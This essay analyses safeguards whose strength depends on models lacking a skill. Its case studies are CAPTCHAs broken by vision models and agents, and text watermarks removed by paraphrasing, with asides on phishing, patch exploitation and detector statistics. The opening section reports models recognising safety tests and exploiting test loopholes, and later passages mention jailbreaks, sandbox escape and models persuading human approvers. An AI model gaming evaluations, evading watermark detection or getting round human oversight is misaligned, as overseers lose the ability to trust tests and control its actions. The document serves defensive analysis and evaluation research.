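# When a Safety Defense Can Be Defeated by What the Model Does Best

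## How a safeguard can depend on the skill it restrains

A safeguard on an AI system is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and test them before release, universities use detectors to check whether a machine wrote an essay, and police forces publish checklists for spotting fraudulent email. Some safeguards hold however skilled the attacker is, whether the attacker is a person, a person using a model, or a model acting alone. Others, called skill-dependent safeguards, hold only while the models they face are poor at some particular thing, such as writing fluently or finding flaws in a program. Skill-dependent safeguards can fail without anyone trying to defeat them. A company that trains a model to write better code for its customers also makes it better at finding holes in code, including the code that confines the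 model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 leading models, describes abilities of this sort as "inherently dual-use".

Safety testing is one example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A behavioural test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. For a long time, one reason to expect this was that models could not tell the two apart. Probably no developer had to train models to recognise tests, because working out what kind of situation a text comes from is a large part of what makes a model useful.

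### Secrets and skills

A password is the clearest example of a safeguard that depends on a secret. There are about 3 × 10²¹ possible strings of twelve letters and digits, counting capitals separately, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 100,000 years to try them all. Getting better at writing or programming doesn't make a string chosen at random easier to guess, because it has no pattern to reason about. Skill can still help an attacker talk the owner into giving the password away, find a flaw in the software that checks it, or guess a password that someone invented, since invented passwords do have patterns.

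Phishing emails are fraudulent messages that try to get the reader to click a link, send money or hand over personal information. The usual advice on spotting them has long included looking for bad spelling and grammar. Fraudsters could read this advice too, but it still worked because many of them did not write clean English. The World Economic Forum's *AI will make scam emails harder to spot, say experts* raises the concern that generative AI now helps them avoid such mistakes. Spelling and grammar are still on the checklists from Report Fraud, the UK police's fraud-reporting service, and in *How to spot a phishing email*, from the government campaign Stop! Think Fraud, but both add in brackets that phishing emails are "getting more sophisticated than they used to be".

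The rule that language mistakes give away a phishing email may still work. Laura Pooley, a senior information security officer at Jisc, which runs the network for UK universities, writes that phishing emails written by AI generally contain no language mistakes. But she also cites a count by the security firm Hoxhunt, in which AI had written between 0.4% and 4.7% of 386,000 malicious emails. Most of the fraudsters in that sample had not used AI, though it was available to them. So a safeguard can keep working for a while because attackers haven't changed their habits, even after they become able to defeat it. Anyone who counted only successful attacks would not notice that attackers had gained this ability.

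Software updates offer a more serious example. Developers publish security fixes before those fixes reach every user, and a published fix reveals something about the flaw. Users were protected during this "patch gap" mostly because turning a fix into an attack took a lot of time and expertise. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe an offline experiment in which a model that anyone can download turned fixes into attacks without human input. It compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome, though they think a stronger model might. Developers were releasing fixes much as they always had, but turning those fixes into attacks had become cheaper.

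### Three questions to ask of any safeguard

Recognising a test is a skill of the guarded model itself, so its developer can at least try to measure that skill and hold the model back. A phishing filter, by contrast, has to withstand whichever model the fraudster can get hold of, and the filter's maker has no control over that. If any capable model will do, a safeguard lasts only until a model that is free to download has the skill. The UK AI Security Institute, using outside data, put the lag between proprietary and open models at four to eight months.

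The skill may also belong to a person using a model. The institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). When the safeguard is a person's lack of expertise, testing the model alone could easily measure the wrong thing.

Defenders can often use the same skill. A model that finds flaws in code can help the people who repair it. People can also improve. In *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, Yildirim (2026) reports that researchers at the Australian National University trained participants to recognise AI-generated faces by attending to six characteristics, in some cases with "near-perfect accuracy".

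But this works only if there is something left to notice. A practised eye can spot the faint irregularities an image generator leaves in a face, but even a very good spell-checker can't flag an email that has no errors. The defender then has to check something else, such as whether the bank really sent it. Skill may also improve a step that isn't the bottleneck. In the patch gap, a developer with a good model may write the fix sooner, but that doesn't protect users who haven't installed it.

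Many safeguards rest partly on the skill they restrain and partly on something that skill does not supply, such as a secret key or a physical barrier. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise generated text or images, may depend on a secret key and still not survive thorough rewording. A sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, is only as secure as its code unless someone has also physically disconnected it from the network. A person who must approve a model's actions can veto them, but the veto is worth less if the model can persuade that person to approve. The strongest component of a mixed safeguard is therefore a poor guide to its overall strength, because the safeguard is still skill-dependent if skill alone can get around the key, however long the key is.

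### Counting what a detector catches

Many of these safeguards are detectors, and two numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of marked or machine-made items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked or human-made items that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a university runs a detector on 1,000 essays written by humans and 100 written by machines. The detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, so it flags 10 of the human essays and 90 of the machine ones. One accusation in ten is therefore false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one human essay in a hundred. The share of false accusations rises when fewer essays are machine-written. With only 10 machine essays, the detector would flag 9 of them and the same 10 human essays, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

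A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, and vice versa, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. A fair comparison fixes the false positive rate, at 1% for example, and counts how many machine-written texts the detector catches.

Scaling is the change in a model's abilities as its size, training or computing power grows. In the university's case, it would affect the detection rate. If three successive models were each trained with ten times the computing power of the one before, the detector might catch 90 of the first model's 100 essays, 80 of the second's and 70 of the third's, while still flagging 10 humans each time. The share of accusations that are false would rise from 10% to 11% and then 12.5%, and the number of machine essays that get through would triple from 10 to 30.

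### What it means to erode predictably

The claim that a safeguard will erode as models improve can mean several things, which need very different amounts of evidence. The weakest version is that the safeguard gets weaker as models get better (*direction*). A stronger version is that the weakening follows a measurable curve (*rate*). The strongest is that the curve also gives the right answer for models not used to fit it (*forecast*). The invented figures of 90, 80 and 70 meet the first two standards, because they fall along a straight line. Extending that line gives a forecast of 60 for a fourth model. The forecast would hold up reasonably well if the real result were 58, but a result of 35 would make the curve useless for forecasting even though the direction was right.

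Emberson and Das (2026), in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, found that US adults identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. This fits an expert's comment in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* that distorted fingers and other obvious flaws have largely disappeared. The two averages show the direction of change but are too few to show its pace over time, and the Australian result suggests that the decline is partly specific to people without training.

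The relationship can also appear to run the other way. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak, that is, to get it to comply with certain malicious requests that it should refuse. This is probably because its developer had strengthened the safeguard in the meantime. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A proper test of the relationship's direction has to keep the safeguard the same and vary only the model.

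The rate is harder to measure because it has to be plotted against ability, which has no agreed unit. The best-known attempt to define one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve for the chance of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, an exponential curve fitted the growth in time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

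According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks in METR's original plot doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. For cybersecurity tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that length doubled roughly every eight months, or nearly tripled in a year, based on models released up to October 2025. The institute regards eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace may have been faster.

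Not every skill improves this quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work requiring judgment and, when asked to design new evaluations, produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A safeguard that depends on models being bad at coding will presumably fail sooner than one that depends on their having poor judgment.

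A more basic objection applies to all such curves. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI tests rank models without measuring the distance between them, so a small step in score might reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. If so, a curve can still show the direction of a trend, but its rate is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If someone plotted a detector's failures against time horizon, a bend in the curve could come entirely from the time-horizon scale.

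Forecasting has a mixed record even for general ability, where data are plentiful. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points for models without reasoning. A forecaster who extended the older line for two years would have expected a gain of 12 points, while the newer line gives 28. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared candidate curves by how well each one predicted data not used to fit it. Across the three measures that showed a speed-up, two separate straight lines, one for each type of model, predicted best. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above both the previous high of 169 and the reasoning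 line. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point.

To forecast how well a safeguard will work, researchers need to know how its protection changes as models become more skilled, as well as how skilled the models will be. Someone could know exactly how well next year's models will write without knowing how many of their essays the university's detector will catch. Finding out requires running the same detector against a range of weak and strong models, then checking whether the resulting curve holds for a new one.

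## CAPTCHAs and machine vision

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to tell people from programs, such as typing out a distorted word or picking the photographs that show a bus. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003), the paper that set out the theory of such tests, describes an online poll that the website Slashdot ran in November 1999 on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Researchers have published attacks on CAPTCHAs ever since the paper appeared, so the record is unusually long for a skill-dependent safeguard.

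### A test built on an unsolved problem

Nobody can prove that programs will always fail a test that people pass. If the brain is a kind of program, at least one program already passes. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore borrowed an approach from cryptography. Cryptographers assume, without proof, that large numbers are hard to factor, because nobody has found a fast way to do it. They then prove that anyone who could break a particular cipher could also factor large numbers.

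The CAPTCHA paper bases security on a hard AI problem instead of factoring. Under its definition, most people must pass the test, and anyone with a program that passes more often than a stated rate must be able to turn that program into a solution to a hard AI problem. "Hard" means that no current program can solve the problem and that AI researchers agree a solution is difficult to find. The paper calls this a "win-win situation" because either the test holds and websites can keep programs out, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem.

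The definition also requires the designer to publish how the test works and hide only the random choices made each time. A test drawn from a secret book would not qualify, because anyone who obtained the book could pass without advancing AI. Passing a CAPTCHA in this sense therefore depends almost entirely on skill.

In practice, breaking a CAPTCHA did not always advance machine vision. By 2002 two researchers had a program that passed Yahoo!'s distorted-word test about 80% of the time, and they considered it real progress in reading text. But nobody had proved that passing the test required solving the general problem of reading text. Some later image puzzles had flaws that let attackers pass without recognising any images, according to *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024), so those attacks taught the field nothing about vision.

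### From distorted text to browsing agents

*User Perception of CAPTCHAs* also cites a design target from earlier work, under which people should succeed at least 90% of the time and scripts less than 0.01%. Text puzzles missed this target early on. One attack on a puzzle called Gimpy succeeded 33% of the time, 3,300 times the permitted rate.

Google then broke its own text puzzles as a by-product of work to improve its maps. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network built to read house numbers in street photographs. A similar network read the hardest text puzzles from reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, with 99.8% accuracy. The researchers said that reCAPTCHA as a whole was no weaker, because it already used other evidence about each visitor.

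In 2014 Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which asks visitors who might be bots to pick out images. The survey *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021) lists an attack that solved 70.78% of Google's image puzzles and 83.5% of Facebook's. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reports a success rate of 84.74% on 701 of Google's puzzles. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reached 100%.

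The increase from 70.78% to 100% is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is the success rate per puzzle and the second is the success rate per visit, however many puzzles the visit took. The bot needed an average of 2.71 puzzles per visit and the human needed 3.50, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and only one person took part.

Newer puzzles ask visitors to drag, count or follow a rule, and for a while these held up better. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li et al., May 2025) tested agents, meaning models that operate a web browser, on 20 kinds of puzzle. The best agent solved 40.0%, and people solved 93.3%. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., February 2026) reported that leading models solved one puzzle of that generation every time and a harder one, called Bingo, 80% to 90% of the time. These later figures are for individual puzzles, not an average over all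 20 kinds, so they do not show that the overall solve rate rose from 40% to 90%.

Liu and colleagues also designed 27 new kinds of puzzle. People still did very well on them, but leading agents scored in single digits, partly because the researchers had screened out designs that agents could solve.

Another way to make a puzzle harder is to check how the visitor answers as well as what the answer is. In June, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.0% of ordinary puzzles, but no agent passed more than 45.0% when the test also examined the clicks and drags behind each answer. By October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 passed 66.7% of puzzles of this sort, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.4 using the same agent software.

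The old image grids have become cheap to solve. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free models on an ordinary laptop to pass 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions.

### Why harder puzzles stopped helping

Von Ahn and colleagues proposed setting more puzzles as programs improved. A program that passes one puzzle in ten passes two in a row only once in a hundred tries. As the gap between the success rates of people and programs narrows, the number of puzzles needed generally grows as one over the square of that gap.

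Suppose people solve 90% of puzzles, a program solves 10%, and each attempt is independent. A website can meet the design target with eight puzzles if it admits anyone who solves at least six. If the program improves to 50%, halving the gap, the website needs 31 puzzles and must require 26 correct answers. At 15 to 26 seconds per puzzle, the test grows from two or three minutes to about eight to thirteen. Once the program does as well as people, the website can't tell them apart with any number of puzzles.

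Those timings come from *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023), in which 1,400 participants solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. The study compared their results with published figures for programs.

| Puzzle | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Programs, seconds | Programs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
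| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The figures for programs come from earlier papers, so people and programs were not tested head-to-head. The human accuracy for text is the rate at which participants agreed with one another, and it rises from 65% to 85% overall if capitalization is ignored. On Google's reCAPTCHA images the comparison is close, and another study, *Dazed & Confused* (2023), found that people solved them in 10.4 seconds with 93% accuracy, which is faster and more accurate than the program in the table. The evidence that programs had overtaken people by 2023 is therefore strong for text and hCaptcha but weak for reCAPTCHA's images.

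Making CAPTCHAs harder mostly hurt people. On hCaptcha's harder setting, participants' accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.6%. In a follow-up study, Searles and colleagues paid people to finish, but 174 of 574 still quit early. Participants were more likely to quit when the puzzles were part of creating an account. A website that wants customers has to avoid losing many of them this way. It also has to admit people with poor eyesight and older people, who were slower on nearly every type of CAPTCHA. Plesner and colleagues observe that a good CAPTCHA has to fit between the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent human, a gap that is now narrow.

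### Stopping an attacker and raising the cost

One reply is that CAPTCHAs never had to be unsolvable, because adding a cost to every fake account was often enough. Attackers with money could get past CAPTCHAs even when programs failed, by paying people to solve them, and businesses grew up to supply this labour. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) found that commercial solving services, some of them apparently automated, reached success rates of 90% in most cases.

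The cost of passing a CAPTCHA once is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite an earlier system, built on a commercial model, that solved 60.7% of puzzles at 2.4 cents per attempt, or about 4 cents per pass. A million fake accounts would cost about $40,000. That deters a spammer who expects to earn one cent from each account, but not one who expects ten.

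Free models remove most of that charge, but they still take time. In Sivakorn and Gottlieb's trial, a successful session lasted 81 seconds on average and a failed one 282. A single laptop running one session at a time would manage roughly 800 passes a day and need more than three years to reach a million. An attacker with many machines could go faster but would have to pay for them.

The reply is right about bulk abuse, at least for now, but it is much weaker where a single pass is enough to cause harm. Liu and colleagues argue that even a 50% success rate is a critical failure, since one breach can expose sensitive data. The price also falls as models get cheaper, while genuine visitors still spend the same 15 to 26 seconds.

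### What replaced the puzzles

Many websites now judge visitors by their behaviour. The newest version of Google's service, reCAPTCHA v3, gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1 instead of setting a puzzle. The score is based on signals collected in the background, and the website decides what score is good enough. Google's systems also consider a visitor's browsing history. Plesner and colleagues found that their bot faced an average of 8.38 puzzles per visit with an empty history, but only 2.71 with a real user's.

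A browsing history takes time to build up, and improving a model does not give it one, although an attacker might steal or buy one. Moving a mouse like a person, however, is a skill, and the jump from 11.1% to 66.7% suggests that agents can learn it quickly.

Behavioural checks also have drawbacks. *Dazed & Confused* criticises reCAPTCHA v2 as a way of tracking people and getting free image labels under the guise of security. Someone with little browsing history may also look suspicious, and websites often give such visitors a picture puzzle as a second chance. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link, because a bot that fails the behavioural check then receives a puzzle it can solve.

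Rate limits cap the number of attempts from one account or network address. They work because accounts and addresses are scarce, and a model's skill does not directly change that. In Plesner and colleagues' trial, reCAPTCHA effectively blocked a bot after about 20 runs from the same address. But *Dazed & Confused* cites an earlier attack that passed more than 50,000 checkbox tests a day from one address, so the protection depends heavily on where the operator sets the limit. A strict limit can also shut out people who share an address, such as those in an office.

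Device attestation lets a website check that a visitor's phone or computer is genuine. A chip in the device signs a statement with a secret key, and the website checks the statement. The method depends on the key staying secret and on the website trusting the manufacturer. An attacker has to buy real devices, but the check doesn't show that a person is using them, so an agent running on a genuine phone could pass.

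Proof of personhood tries to give each person one credential, issued after a check such as an identity document or an iris scan. It depends on the issuer being honest and careful, and on people not selling or lending their credentials. Even a perfect system would show only that an account belongs to a real person, who could still let a program use it.

### Direction and timing

In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues noted that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually, and von Ahn's group planned for this. A website could switch to a new kind of puzzle once programs could solve the old one. Because a visitor must answer within a short time, a later breakthrough could not undo past tests the way it could expose old encrypted messages.

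They gave no timetable, and later results would not have supported a reliable one. The puzzles and the measure of success kept changing, so the published rates do not form a single trend. The October 2026 results allow a fairer comparison because the puzzles and agent software were held fixed. Even there, the success rate rose by 55.6 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and by 22.2 from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. Skill at one kind of test was also a poor guide to skill at another. In *HLL*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more ordinary puzzles than any other model but came third when the test examined how agents answered.

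The timing was even harder to predict because some websites kept using CAPTCHAs that machines could already read. Google's network read distorted text almost perfectly in 2013, yet when Searles and colleagues inspected 200 popular websites for their 2023 study, 14 still used distorted-text CAPTCHAs.

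## Text watermarks and paraphrasing

A text watermark is a hidden pattern that the company running a model puts in its output, and anyone with the company's secret key can test for it. Unlike a CAPTCHA, it doesn't depend on something machines can't do, so it doesn't weaken merely because models learn to write more like people. But the pattern lies in the exact words, and language models are good at paraphrasing, which changes the words while keeping the meaning.

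The issue became more pressing in August 2026, when EU law began to require AI companies to mark machine-written text.

### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses a random number to pick the next token. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls the day's weather cold and then needs a second adjective. A model would hardly ever choose "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both plausible, and readers rarely care which one it picks. A few hundred words of ordinary prose contain many such choices, and a watermark is a pattern hidden in them.

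Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. *DMark* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most widely adopted. Before each new token, the software feeds the secret key and the token or tokens just written into a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses that number to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, with a fixed share of the tokens, written γ, on the green list. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model chooses as usual. The lists depend on the preceding tokens, so "grey" may be green after one word and red after another.

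The effect of the bonus depends on how open the choice is. Wu and colleagues mostly used a bonus of 2, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the chance of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. Anthropic's example of a closed choice is the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". If the model gives "Mathematica" a 99% chance, but it is red and all the alternatives are green, the chance of a wrong word rises from 1% to about 7%. A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but produces more wrong words. Wu and colleagues found that a bonus of 5 or more gave near-perfect detection but noticeably worse text.

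The detector needs the key and the text, but it doesn't need the model. It repeats the sorting for each of the T tokens and counts how many are green. If that count is g, the score is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The score therefore measures how surprising the surplus would be if the writer had never seen the lists.

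### Signal and length

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector counts 130, z is about 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 90,000 times. This estimate assumes that tokens behave like independent coin tosses, which is not true of very repetitive text.

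If paraphrasing destroys half the signal, only 115 tokens are green and the score falls to about 2.1. Around one unmarked text in 60 scores at least that high. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would miss the text, because its threshold is about 2.3. An 800-token text that lost the same proportion of its signal would have 460 green tokens, compared with the 400 expected by chance. With a standard deviation of about 14, that brings the score back to 4.2.

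The surplus grows in proportion to length, while chance fluctuations grow only with its square root. A text must therefore be four times as long to make up for losing half the signal, and a hundred times as long to make up for losing nine tenths. This explains why length matters, but it doesn't provide a practical way to remove or recover a watermark, because real paraphrases don't destroy a fixed share of the signal and an email can't be lengthened after it is sent.

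*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested how text length affects watermark detection in real paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and by Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing. It measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection). Paraphrasing seemed to defeat detection at 200 to 300 tokens, but by 600 tokens the AUC had recovered to above 0.9 for both models.

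GPT-3.5 also tended to summarise long passages, sometimes cutting more than half of the text. A text cut in half would score about 30% lower even if its share of green tokens stayed the same, so some of the drop in score that researchers attribute to rewording may come from shortening.

### How SynthID-Text differs

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, also uses a secret key and the preceding words, but it adds no bonus to the scores. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes its method as a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities, a function seeded with the key ranks them, and the highest-ranked candidate wins.

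A tournament with two candidates shows why this method distorts the text less. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, the two draws match half the time and the key has no effect. In the other half, the key determines the winner. The chance of "grey" is therefore 75% when the key favours it and 25% when the key favours "overcast", which averages to the original 50%. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99%, both draws are "Mathematica" about 98% of the time, and the error rate over many contexts stays at 1%.

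Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its model Claude and says the method changes only the source of the randomness. The detector averages the scores the key assigns to the words in the text and checks whether the average is higher than chance would explain.

According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text's effect on quality by serving a watermarked model to some Gemini chatbot users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ statistically significantly from those for the unmarked model, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. SynthID-Text therefore removes a good reason for companies not to watermark. But it offers no special protection against paraphrasing, because its signal also depends on which words follow which, so changing one word can spoil the evidence from the next word too.

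### What rewording does to detection

Wu and colleagues designed their watermark for diffusion language models, which can fill in a passage's words in any order. A green list depends on the preceding token, which was available for only 67% of positions in one of their experiments. Their best scheme predicts the missing neighbours and uses the tokens on both sides. On 200-token texts, its detection rate was 92.0% to 99.5% at a 1% false positive rate.

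The detection rate was 72.6% after Dipper paraphrased the texts and 51.2% after GPT-5-nano, a small general-purpose model, paraphrased them. The ordinary green-list scheme, adapted to the same kind of model, detected only 29.6% and 17.0%, respectively, although it had detected only 49.6% to 71.2% of texts before paraphrasing.

In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the tokens at random, and their best scheme still detected 83.6% of the texts. Random replacement quickly makes a text useless, so it is little help to an attacker. A paraphraser can change many more words and keep the text readable, so the strength of this safeguard depends on how well the attacker can paraphrase.

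te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, studied watermarks for a company whose model has been stolen. A mark added while the model chooses its words is no help there, because the thief controls that step. They instead trained a preference for green tokens into the model itself. They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts, and put the preference into just three experts. Across eight models, the average detection rate was 92.5% at a false positive rate of 1%.

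They then had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, paraphrase texts from two of the marked models. The detection rate fell from 95.3% to 34.9% for OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek. The paraphrases stayed fairly close in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.63 on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones score 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

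With the same paraphraser, detection rates for the two watermarked models differed by 22 percentage points. In Wu and colleagues' test, the gap between the paraphrasers Dipper and GPT-5-nano was 21 points. The detection rate after paraphrasing can evidently depend as much on the watermarked model as on the paraphraser.

Results for the green-list scheme alone also vary widely. In *Signature vs. Substance*, Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025) tested it with the language model OPT-1.3B on a large collection of web text. Paraphrasing by Llama-3-8B reduced the AUC from 0.95 to 0.80. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) used the same model and collection. Their version was perfectly detectable before paraphrasing, but four paraphrasers reduced the AUC to between about 0.47 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing. Differences in text length and watermark settings may explain much of this variation,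 but they mean that no single figure can describe how well green lists survive paraphrasing.

Ng and colleagues tested three watermarking schemes, including SynthID-Text, on texts from 100 prompts and found a trade-off between removing the watermark and preserving the quality of the text. Crude changes to individual words multiplied grammatical errors by about nine to eleven in one scheme's texts, whereas rewording by neural models reduced the number of errors but still lost some of the meaning. This trade-off protects the watermark to some extent, but it is probably the part of the protection that better models will weaken most directly.

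### Marking sentences instead of words

If rewording changes a text's words but keeps its meaning, one possible defense is to put the watermark in the meaning. In sentence-level schemes, the model writes several versions of its next sentence and keeps one whose meaning matches a secret pattern.

AliMark, a scheme by Li and colleagues, has the model write 64 candidates for each sentence. Another program turns each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and AliMark reduces that list to eight bits, each a 0 or a 1. It keeps the candidate that best matches the next eight bits of a secret sequence, even if the match is not exact. If the bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each candidate would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight, and at least one of the 64 would do so about 22% of the time.

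In earlier sentence-level schemes, each sentence's pattern depended on the sentence before it. Paraphrasers often split or merge sentences, and a single such change could spoil the evidence from neighbouring sentences. AliMark uses one continuous secret sequence of bits, so a split or merger mostly shifts the later bits along. Its detector tries joining and dividing sentences to find the arrangement that best fits the sequence.

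The following detection rates are at a 5% false positive rate, for texts that OPT-1.3B generated from the opening sentences of book summaries. SemStamp and PMark are earlier sentence-level schemes.

| Watermark | Not paraphrased | Simple paraphraser | Dipper | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 26.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| SemStamp | 91.4% | 70.8% | 26.7% | 22.0% |
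| PMark | 97.0% | 86.0% | 30.4% | 33.0% |
| AliMark | 100% | 95.6% | 61.6% | 66.6% |

The simple paraphraser rewrites one sentence at a time, while Dipper and GPT-3.5 rework whole passages. AliMark keeps about twice as much of its detection rate against these two as the next best scheme does. The near-zero detection rates for green lists and SynthID-Text don't measure how much of either mark remains in the text. A detector that flagged texts at random would catch 5% of them at this threshold, so rates near zero suggest that paraphrased texts are distributed differently from the human texts that Li and colleagues used to set the threshold.

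AliMark needs many candidates per sentence to work well. With 8 instead of 64, its detection rate after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 falls from 66.6% to 29.6%. Generating many candidates from the same prompt costs less than generating the same number of separate texts, but the expense would still be noticeable for a company with millions of users. On web text, the full version detected 49.8% after paraphrasing by Dipper and 51.6% after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5. A false positive rate of 5% is also too high for many uses. At the university with 1,000 human essays, it would mean 50 false accusations.

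Paraphrasing can weaken even a watermark based on meaning. Guo and colleagues tested SIR, which is designed to withstand paraphrasing by choosing its favoured words according to the meaning of the preceding text. Of their four schemes, SIR was the easiest to detect before paraphrasing, with an AUC of 0.99, and the hardest afterwards, at 0.64.

### Whether better models do more damage

All these tests support the claim that paraphrasing weakens watermarks. They don't establish whether better paraphrasers weaken watermarks more, because none of the studies varies only the paraphraser's ability.

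Wu and colleagues come closest to showing a trend, because the newer, general-purpose GPT-5-nano reduced detection more than the older Dipper. But the two are different kinds of model, and Wu and colleagues limited how much Dipper could change the text while giving GPT-5-nano a general request to paraphrase. The gap also depends on the threshold. It was 21 points at a false positive rate of 1%, but 9 points at 5%, where detection rates were 89.2% for Dipper and 80.2% for GPT-5-nano.

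Li and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem, because some of their paraphrasers work on sentences and others on whole passages. The ranking of the paraphrasers also changes with the model that wrote the watermarked text. On book summaries, AliMark did better against GPT-3.5 than against Dipper when OPT-1.3B wrote the text, but worse when the newer Qwen3-1.7B wrote it. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so even a consistent result would be weak evidence about current models.

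A fair test would give the same watermarked texts and the same instruction to successive models from one family. It would also have to check the length and meaning of the outputs, because a model that summarises or drifts off the subject can remove a watermark without being a better paraphraser.

The curve may flatten, because a paraphraser can't remove more signal than the text contains, and a small free model already removes most of it in some cases. A more capable model might then remove little more of the watermark but preserve more of the original's accuracy and style. Detection rates alone would understate the attacker's gain, because the attacker would no longer have to accept slightly worse text.

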